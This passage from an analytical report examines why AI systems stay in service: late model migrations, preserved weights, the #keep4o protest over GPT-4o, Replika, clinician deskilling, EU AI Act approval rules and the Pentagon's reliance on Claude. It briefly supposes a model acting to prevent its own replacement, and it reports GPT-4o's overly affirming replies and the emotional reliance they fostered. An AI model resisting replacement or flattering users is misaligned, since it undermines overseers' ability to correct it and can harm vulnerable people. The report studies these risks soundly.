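Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a late migration to the logarithm of the number of days' notice. If 89 per cent of migrations are late, the odds are 89 to 11, or about 8.1. In the version corrected for false matches, the coefficient was −1.36, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39. This would reduce odds of 8.1 to about 3.2, or 76 per cent late. By this estimate, an extra two months would help some applications, but most would still migrate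 late.

Even this estimate depends heavily on one case. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, and only about 14 per cent of migrations from it came late. But developers had to rewrite part of their application to leave the API, whereas they could have replaced a model by changing a name. The extra work may have made them plan ahead.

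Without that case, the difference between providers is much smaller. Kim's raw figures for individual retirements, when combined, show that about 78 per cent of migrations were late across five OpenAI retirements with six to eight months' notice, and 86 per cent across six Anthropic retirements with two to four months'. In some cases, longer notice coincided with more late migrations. Migrations from GPT-4 Vision were late in 97 per cent of cases after six months' notice, compared with 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 after two. Differences between the providers' customers could explain as much as the notice does.

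Google's postponement of Gemini 2.0 Flash's shutdown offers another test of whether developers work towards deadlines. Migrations continued at between 23 and 29 a week from February to July 2026, with only a small dip after the postponement and no surge after the shutdown. If developers were working towards deadlines, migrations should have increased before each date and fallen when Google moved it. Developers may not take a date seriously once it has moved, but Kim notes that the projects may also have depended less on this model, or that Google may have shut it down gradually.

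### How much work a migration takes

The amount of code that developers had to change depended on the type of application:

| Type of application | Commits | Median files changed | Median lines added | Late (raw share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches stored documents | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

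This agrees with the earlier account, in which fine-tuned models and stored embeddings tie an application most strongly to particular weights. The figure for fine-tuned models is rough because it comes from only 62 commits. Among the migrations the two researchers confirmed, the three more complex types had medians of 224 to 411 lines.

Few developers had prepared their code for a change of model. In 94 per cent of cases they had written the model's name into the program instead of keeping it in a separate settings file. Only 3 per cent had an abstraction layer, which is code between an application and its model that lets developers swap the model in one place. Projects with this layer needed only small changes, but they migrated no earlier than the rest.

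Lines of code don't measure the work of checking that the new model behaves acceptably. For the triage assistant, changing the model's name might take a minute, but rerunning the tests on thousands of past cases would take far longer. Most developers in Kim's study seem to have done little of this checking. They mentioned a set of tests for comparing behaviour in only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages, although some may have tested without saying so.

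The programming is also getting easier. AI assistants were listed as co-authors of 43 per cent of the matched commits, and OpenAI now suggests that customers ask Codex, its programming agent, to do the migration.

### Whether developers change provider or learn to prepare

Developers rarely left a provider after it retired a model they used. Of the commits that named a new model, 8 per cent switched providers and another 16 per cent added a second provider but kept the first. Developers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than the others.

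Developers did not prepare earlier after they had been through a retirement, either. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements. In these projects, 73 per cent of migrations were late at the first retirement, and the same share were late at subsequent ones. With so few projects, an improvement of up to 13 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Developers did respond faster after the first retirement, with the median delay falling from 45 days to 22. Those who face frequent retirements may therefore learn to repair an application quickly but not to act before it fails.

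All these projects are public, and many are probably small or experimental. A bank or hospital with a support contract might prepare much better, but it would also have more to test and more people to consult. Abandoned projects are missing from the study, so it can't show how many applications never recovered.

Despite these gaps, Kim's results help explain why providers can retire models when so many applications are unprepared. Customers bear most of the disruption, and few leave. Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and the end of November 2026, and it did not lengthen the notice periods it announced that year. The number of broken applications has so far done little to deter providers from retiring hosted models. That might change if a few very large customers, or a regulator, insisted on keeping a particular version.

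### Preserved weights and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model takes it away from users who value it, stops researchers from comparing it with newer models, and may create risks to safety and to the model's own welfare. For example, a model that expects to be replaced might act to prevent it.

Anthropic's commitment to preserve retired weights is partly meant to reduce these problems, and the company hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. Storing weights is far cheaper than serving them because it doesn't tie up the chips needed to answer requests. Preservation also makes retirement easier to reverse, as Collingridge would have recommended. If removing a model caused unexpected harm, the provider could restore it, as long as it still had suitable hardware and software. But Anthropic's customers have no right to demand that a model be restored, so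 they still have to migrate.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, unusually, decided to keep it available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. A model that Anthropic's retirement table lists as retired may therefore still be available. The decision also shows that limited capacity doesn't always force a company to withdraw an old model, since Anthropic was willing to set some aside for one that was almost two years old.

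This is a mild form of frozen weights, but Anthropic chose it and can end it. The risk would be greater if a provider kept a model running despite a known fault because too many customers needed it. The published retirement schedules show no case of this, but they would not reveal private arrangements, such as the dedicated capacity OpenAI may sell after a shutdown.

### Open-weight models

When a cloud company retires an open-weight model, it only stops running its own copy. Neither it nor the developer can withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded. Azure, for instance, scheduled its hosted version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for retirement on 13 June 2026. Customers who wanted to keep using the model could run the same weights on their own computers or pay another company to run them.

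This makes open-weight models attractive to people who are tired of migrating. The forum participant who threatened to leave OpenAI mentioned "stable" open-source models, and someone used the title of another thread to ask OpenAI to publish the weights of Sora 2, a video model it had scheduled for shutdown in September 2026 without recommending a replacement. In March 2026 RWTH Aachen, a German university, announced that it would drop GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from its AI service, and made gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the default. The university's notice, *Default Model Update and gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini Model Discontinuation*, does not give a reason, so fear of another retirement may have played no part.

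If retirements push customers towards open-weight models, those who most need stability will end up with weights that nobody can recall. A hospital could keep its approved triage model for as long as it had the hardware, without asking the developer for an extension. But if researchers later found a dangerous fault, the developer could only publish a warning and a corrected version, and each hospital would have to decide whether to install it.

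## How user attachment and lost skills keep a system in service

People can keep a system in place even where no software depends on it. Some become attached to a particular model and fight its removal. Others hand over work they used to do themselves, and after some years they can no longer do it unaided. Attachment mainly makes it hard to change a model's weights or behaviour, while lost skills make it hard to change the role it fills.

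### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

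OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming creative ideas to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. But the service they got back was not quite the same. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) lists this switching among users' main complaints in the following months.

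On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. This time it did not reverse the decision. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

The 0.1 per cent figure may understate the group's size. OpenAI did not say whether it had counted free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If it had, and if one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers. Even a small share can be many people, since 0.1 per cent of 100 million daily users is 100,000.

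Developers can keep using GPT-4o's last snapshots through the API until January 2027, but this did not fully help people who missed the model in ChatGPT. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API name that had pointed to ChatGPT's own version of GPT-4o, and Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed snapshot of the later versions. The newest available snapshot dates from November 2024.

ChatGPT kept some of GPT-4o's behaviour after OpenAI withdrew the model. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more support for creative work, a choice of styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This is a loose kind of frozen behaviour, in which a successor has to keep the qualities people liked but need not give the same answers. Having those qualities did not keep GPT-5.1 in service, and OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 11 March,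 less than a month after GPT-4o.

### Why users wanted to keep it

Wu collected 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts published with the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model sort them by content. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
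| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, using one human reader and five models, and their agreement was moderate to good.

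Lai studied the first nine days of the protest more closely. Two researchers read all 1,482 English-language posts in the sample, which came from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another had given the companion a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

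*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments from the same period and contains a similar mixture. One Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost friend, while an English-speaking user complained that GPT-5 reasoned poorly and contradicted itself. All three collections contain only comments that people chose to make in public, so they can't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

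Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a campaign. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent made an argument about users' rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the others. The share was 51.6 per cent among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of these. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were about as likely as the others to discuss grief or friendship. Lai concludes that how a company withdraws a model can matter as much as what it offers instead. The evidence is only suggestive, because someone who complains of being forced is already close to making an argument about rights.

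### Allegations of harm from the same warmth

The qualities that users praised are also the subject of legal claims. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry's AI-generated summary says that the lawsuits prompted OpenAI to retire the model. OpenAI's announcement gives low use and better successors as the reasons and does not mention the lawsuits.

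Some users said GPT-4o had helped them, and one wrote that it had saved them from anxiety and depression. These accounts and the lawsuits' allegations could both be true, since a reply that comforts one person may encourage another in a dangerous belief. Neither can show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed users.

OpenAI had its own doubts about GPT-4o. It rolled back an especially flattering update to the model in April 2025, and it named reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" on X and hoped it would die soon, in a post that Wu says they later deleted. So for six months OpenAI offered subscribers a model that it considered less safe than GPT-5 with respect to emotional reliance.

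*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that attachment of this kind is itself a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. If a developer trains a model to give replies that people enjoy, some people will enjoy them enough to defend the model, including against a correction that makes it less agreeable. There are signs of this in Wu's data, where about a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to model switching, safety mechanisms or other restrictions OpenAI had placed on GPT-4o.

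### Replika in 2023

Users of the companion app Replika had already reversed a similar change. About half of the app's users treat their AI companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users in every country. Companions that had taken part in it the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

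*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit. Negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts grew by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues describe the reaction as mourning and worsening mental health, but they used software to classify emotions from the wording of the posts, which measures mental health only indirectly.

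On 24 March, 49 days after the regulator's order, the company let people who had joined before 1 February restore their original companions, including role-play. The new rules still applied to newer users. Microsoft's practice of closing ageing models on Azure to new customers has a similar effect.

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, who rated their companion as closer than a close friend but not as close as a family member. In another survey, 120 users rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for their companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers recruited both groups from online communities of Replika users, the second with the help of Replika's chief executive, so the results describe devoted users.

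People are less likely to fight to keep a particular system if they think their companion can move to another. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere, according to a study by Jaime Banks that Lai cites. Few of the #keep4o protesters did this. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu classified were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. According to Lai, this was because the protesters thought of the companion as part of the model itself, so they could only get it back by changing OpenAI's mind.

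### How long attachment delayed the change

Users who protested GPT-4o's retirement in August 2025 kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. The size of the protest does not fully explain their success, since Wu's daily counts show that it peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, when it failed. By then OpenAI could point to successors with adjustable warmth, and most people had moved to them. OpenAI had also given clearer advance notice than in August, although two weeks' warning evidently did not calm the people who remained.

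A six-month delay does little harm if the dispute is about tone, but it would be a long time to keep a model in service if it were misleading people or sabotaging their work. GPT-4o is weak evidence of what a company would do in that case, because OpenAI never called the model too dangerous to offer and could reduce the risk by sending sensitive conversations to other models. Replika is a more worrying precedent because the company had made the change under threat of a large fine and still reversed it for existing users within two months.

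### How the alternative to a system disappears

GPT-4o lost supporters as people moved to newer models, but people keep losing skills for as long as an AI system does the work, even if the provider replaces the model every year.

On the day the hospitals install their triage assistant, every nurse in the department has sorted patients without it. Suppose 15 per cent of the nurses leave each year and their replacements never learn to triage unaided. The share who have done it is then 0.85^n after n years:

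| Years since installation | Nurses who have triaged unaided |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 20% |

If the department needs half its nurses to be able to triage, it can switch the assistant off after four years but not after five. It can lose the alternative to the assistant without anyone deciding to give it up. A real department would be worse off, because the nurses who remain would be out of practice.

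In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automated systems supervised by people who had once done the work by hand were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). A company whose staff cope well with system failures in the first few years may therefore wrongly conclude that they always will.

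The same paper applies the argument to computer security. Junior analysts learn by running basic scans, sorting incoming reports and reading logs, so if AI does all of this, nobody gets the experience needed to become a senior analyst. A company that wanted to return to human analysts would have to wait for a new group of juniors to learn the job.

Equipment and procedures disappear as well. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that designers may build AI-run industrial control systems without manual controls, just as a self-driving car may have no steering wheel. Even retrained staff could not run such a plant by hand until it was rebuilt.

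Losing a skill does not always matter. Few people worry that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes are usually minor. Language models do a wider range of work, including writing, reasoning and judgement, and do it less reliably. People also need these broader skills to notice when a model is wrong, so losing them makes faults harder to find and remove.

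Software development is a special case because programmers are the people who replace models. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that organisations may fit their development processes, tests and staff skills to particular AI models, and so come to depend on AI to build their systems as well as run them. AI assistants already help with many migrations, which for now makes any one model easier to replace but would make it harder to stop using AI altogether.

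*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) turns the general argument into a mathematical model with two quantities, people's capability and how much they delegate to AI. The model assumes that learning takes both practice and some existing capability, and that people forget what they don't use. Under these assumptions, people can get trapped. As they delegate more, they practise less and become less capable, which gives them a reason to delegate even more. Once their capability is low, they also relearn slowly, so they recover only gradually after the AI is gone. Park and colleagues fitted the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and they propose regular practice without AI as a remedy. Because the trap follows from the model's assumptions, only observation can show whether real workers fall into it.

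### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known observations come from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the tool's help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

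Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. Two centres started with unusually high detection rates, which might have fallen towards the average anyway. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI,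 also warned against blaming AI alone.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, which is another reason for caution. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

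Even if the tool did cause the decline, three months is a short time to forget a skill that took decades to build. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no AI to rely on. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a tool. A lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, so it matters how doctors perform after the AI is gone.

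Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this in Norway. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres:

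| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss. The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69, but for adenomas instead of polyps.

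The two results are compatible. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the tool, since it did not help them find more polyps.

There is little other evidence. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after the tool was introduced, and rose among those who were already good at it. They caution that doctors may improve over three years for unrelated reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skills only in the Polish study.

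Nobody in these two studies had learned colonoscopy with AI from the start, so the research leaves out the later generations that Bainbridge worried about. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. The results suggest that a hospital could withdraw a detection tool after a few months or a year without lasting damage, but they don't show what would happen after 15 years, when many of its doctors might never have worked without one.

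### The argument about AI lock-in

*AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines AI lock-in as excessive reliance that leaves people less skilled and less able to function independently, and leaves society vulnerable if AI systems fail or an attacker compromises them. This kind of lock-in is closest to a frozen role. It differs from the customer lock-in discussed earlier because switching to another provider would not help.

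They describe the problem at three levels: individuals lose skills, societies come to rely on AI services, and countries risk infrastructure failures. Service disruptions or conflicts between states could make the damage much worse. They argue that AI safety research has concentrated on making models behave well and regulating their social effects, and has neglected the danger of depending on them at all.

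The paper develops this argument through detailed scenarios, which can show how one failure might lead to another, such as an outage becoming a crisis in a country whose staff no longer know the manual procedures. Scenarios can't show how likely that is or how far any country has already gone, so the claim that lock-in is "in progress" needs separate evidence. The Polish study provides some for individuals, but it measured doctors only while they were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian trial also measured doctors after the AI was gone, and found no reliable decline. Evidence at the national level would require something like a count of the hospitals, power companies and government offices that could still work for a week without AI.

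Kim, Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that disappears against its users' wishes, but lost skills also make it harder to remove a system deliberately. A hospital that could not cope with a week-long outage of its triage assistant could not switch the assistant off for a week to investigate a suspected fault. Planning the removal lets the hospital choose the date and bring in extra staff first, but only if people elsewhere still know how to do the work.

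## How certification slows replacement, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude

A hospital may struggle to change its triage assistant even if its nurses can still sort patients without it, because the regulator approved the assistant with one particular model snapshot. Many organisations need similar approval from a regulator, an independent assessor or their own security staff before they use a system, and that approval is usually based on tests of a single version.

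### Why an approval favours the version it covers

When a slightly better model comes out, the hospitals can adopt it only after they have rerun their tests, rewritten the documentation, paid the assessor and waited for an answer. If they keep the current model, they avoid that work and expense, and their approval remains valid. Keeping it is also safer for the managers. If a patient is harmed, a manager who kept the approved model can point to the certificate, but one who pushed for a change will have to defend it, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall.

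A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this slows replacement. Let A be the price of one approval. Suppose newer models improve steadily, so that the monthly loss from staying with the approved one grows by g every month. If the hospitals change models every T months, they pay A/T a month for approvals and lose an average of gT/2 a month by using an older model:

average monthly cost = A/T + gT/2.

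This is lowest when T = √(2A/g). If A is €180,000 and g is €10,000, the hospitals should change models every six months. If an approval cost four times as much, they should change every 12 months. So an expensive approval makes changes less frequent, but the hospitals will still make them if they know what they are losing. However, if nobody has noticed that the model underrates infections in elderly patients, the hospitals will leave that harm out of their estimate of g.

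The time an approval takes can matter more than its price. If an approval takes six months and Anthropic gives only its minimum 60 days' notice of a retirement, the hospitals must start approving a replacement four months before the announcement or go without the assistant for four months. The retired Claude models lasted a median of 14 months, so hospitals that needed 12 months to approve each new model would get about two months' use out of it. They would have good reason to ask for an extension or to choose an open-weight model that nobody can retire.

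### What counts as a new system under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. It puts its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and some medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. A summary from the European Parliament gives the new dates:

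| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

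Before a company can sell an assistant for emergency patient triage, which is one of the listed uses, it will have to carry out a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. (The Act calls this company the provider, but this report calls it the supplier to distinguish it from the provider of the underlying model.) For most listed uses, the supplier does the assessment itself. If the assistant also counts as a medical device, the supplier has to follow the procedure for medical devices, which often involves an independent assessor.

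Under Article 43, a supplier must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the supplier did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The supplier could correct a spelling mistake on the nurses' screen without a new assessment, but would need one if the urgency scores were used to decide which patients to send home, because it had the system assessed only for sorting them.

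Replacing the model is a less certain case. The definition does not mention models, so it depends on whether the replacement affects compliance. It probably does if the supplier's evidence of accuracy consists of tests on the old snapshot. In Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT versions, some items became reliably worse even when the average score rose, which supports a cautious reading.

Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the supplier's legal duties. Its lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to stop technical staff from switching models, even if the staff could do it in a few minutes by changing the model's name.

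### The exemption for systems already on the market

Article 111 gives suppliers a more direct reason to leave a system unchanged. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Under the original Act's preamble, a "significant change" is essentially the same as a substantial modification.

Cuatrecasas notes that if a supplier puts one unit on the market in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Suppose one company sells its first triage assistant in November 2027 and a competitor sells its first in January 2028. The competitor has to meet all the requirements, but the first company can keep selling its assistant to new hospitals without meeting them, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. The amendment postponed the start date for stand-alone systems,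 which also gave companies 16 more months to qualify for the exemption.

This could discourage thorough repairs. If the first company learned that its assistant underestimated infections in the elderly, it could make a small repair and remain exempt. A thorough repair, such as replacing the model, could bring the whole system under the Act. The company would then have to provide documentation, risk management and human oversight, so its lawyers might advise it to make the smaller repair.

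However, the exemption has several limits. The 2024 text of Article 111 gives suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if the systems have not changed. General-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, fall under separate rules. The developer of such a model released before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and leaving the model unchanged does not postpone that date.

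The exemption is also hard to keep for a system that runs on a hosted model. When the provider retires the snapshot, the supplier has to replace it, and the replacement may well count as a significant change. At the pace of recent retirements, an assistant built on a commercial snapshot in late 2027 would probably need a new model by 2029. Companies that run their own models or open-weight ones can keep the exemption for much longer. They therefore have the most to gain from freezing a system, but routine retirement also does the least to limit how long a fault in their systems can last.

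### When the Act requires a correction

Other provisions require suppliers to make changes. Under Article 20, a supplier that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell the organisations that use it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the supplier must also investigate the cause at once and inform the authorities.

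"Reason to think" is a fairly low threshold, since the supplier cannot wait for proof. But the suspected problem has to be a breach of the Act, such as a failure to meet the accuracy requirement. A model whose answers flatter users or conceal uncertainty might not breach any specific requirement, in which case Article 20 would not apply.

Article 20 does not cover exempt systems either, because none of the high-risk rules apply to them until they undergo a significant change. Other laws may still force the supplier to act. A faulty triage assistant could breach the rules on medical devices, and injured patients could sue. But if a hospital had two assistants with the same fault, the AI Act could require the supplier to correct only the one that reached the market later.

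Where Article 20 does apply, it can conflict with the rules on approval. If the best correction is a new model, the supplier may have to complete another conformity assessment before releasing it. The supplier can disable the assistant without one, but then the hospitals lose a system they may no longer be able to work without. Under Article 46, a national authority may allow a system into use for a limited time while the assessment is under way, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The supplier has to request this permission and justify the request, so the time saved depends on how quickly the authority answers.

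Providers cannot avoid the Act's outright prohibitions by leaving a system unchanged, because the exemption in Article 111 does not cover those prohibitions. The 2026 amendment added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the amendment's preamble, the ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A provider may therefore have to retrain a model that has been on the market for years, or add filters to it. Regulators should consider how the model is distributed when they judge whether those measures are adequate, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct copies that other people already hold.

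### How US regulators approve updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to make medical devices easier to update. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to include a "predetermined change control plan" in their application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again.

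In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, including the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. All changes must keep the device within its intended use.

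A plan for a triage assistant might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every six months on recent cases. The new version could go into service only if it recognised at least 95 per cent of urgent patients in a fixed set of test cases and its accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point for any age group. If a version failed either condition, the manufacturer would have to keep the old one or submit a new application.

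A plan lowers the cost of each change, which is A in the earlier formula. If it reduced A from €180,000 to €20,000, the best interval between changes would fall from six months to two. The manufacturer must do extra work on the first application, but can spread the cost of that work over all later updates.

EU law allows something similar, since a change is not a substantial modification if the supplier planned for it in the first assessment. Article 43 confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while under the AI Act a supplier that assesses its own system also judges its own plan. That supplier may discover only later that an authority disagrees, so a cautious one might prefer to leave the system unchanged.

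Neither approach fits a hosted language model well. A manufacturer that retrains its own model can describe the next version in some detail, but a company that builds on a commercial model cannot describe a successor that does not exist yet. Even Microsoft chooses the official replacement for a model on Azure only a few months before retirement. A plan could specify tests that any successor must pass, but the FDA recommends plans with specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and "replace the model with whatever the provider offers next" may be too broad.

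A plan whose tests require agreement with the old model's scores would preserve that model's mistakes, as the hospitals' acceptance test did. A plan also helps only with changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If researchers discovered an unexpected kind of misaligned behaviour, the manufacturer might have to apply for the usual approval to repair it.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

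The US Department of Defense's removal of Claude in 2026 is the best available test of what happens when a large organisation decides to remove a model built into approved systems. Anthropic says it had supported the military on classified networks since June 2024, while Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* dates Claude's clearance to late 2024. Until shortly before the removal, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be in use on those networks.

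Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software, summarised information, and had no connection to weapons. This should have made it easier to remove than a model that controlled other systems.

In some places, though, developers had built a lot around Claude. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Reuters reported in March 2026, in a story published in Air Force Times, that Maven relied on prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source expected Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Pentagon staff had also created their own agents for searching large amounts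 of data, and did not expect them to survive a change of model.

*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how the department's leaders became aware of this dependence. After a US raid on Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a sign that the department might lose access to the model. He warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that there was no alternative. In Michael's account, the department's dependence on Claude was a reason to find other suppliers.

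### The order to remove it

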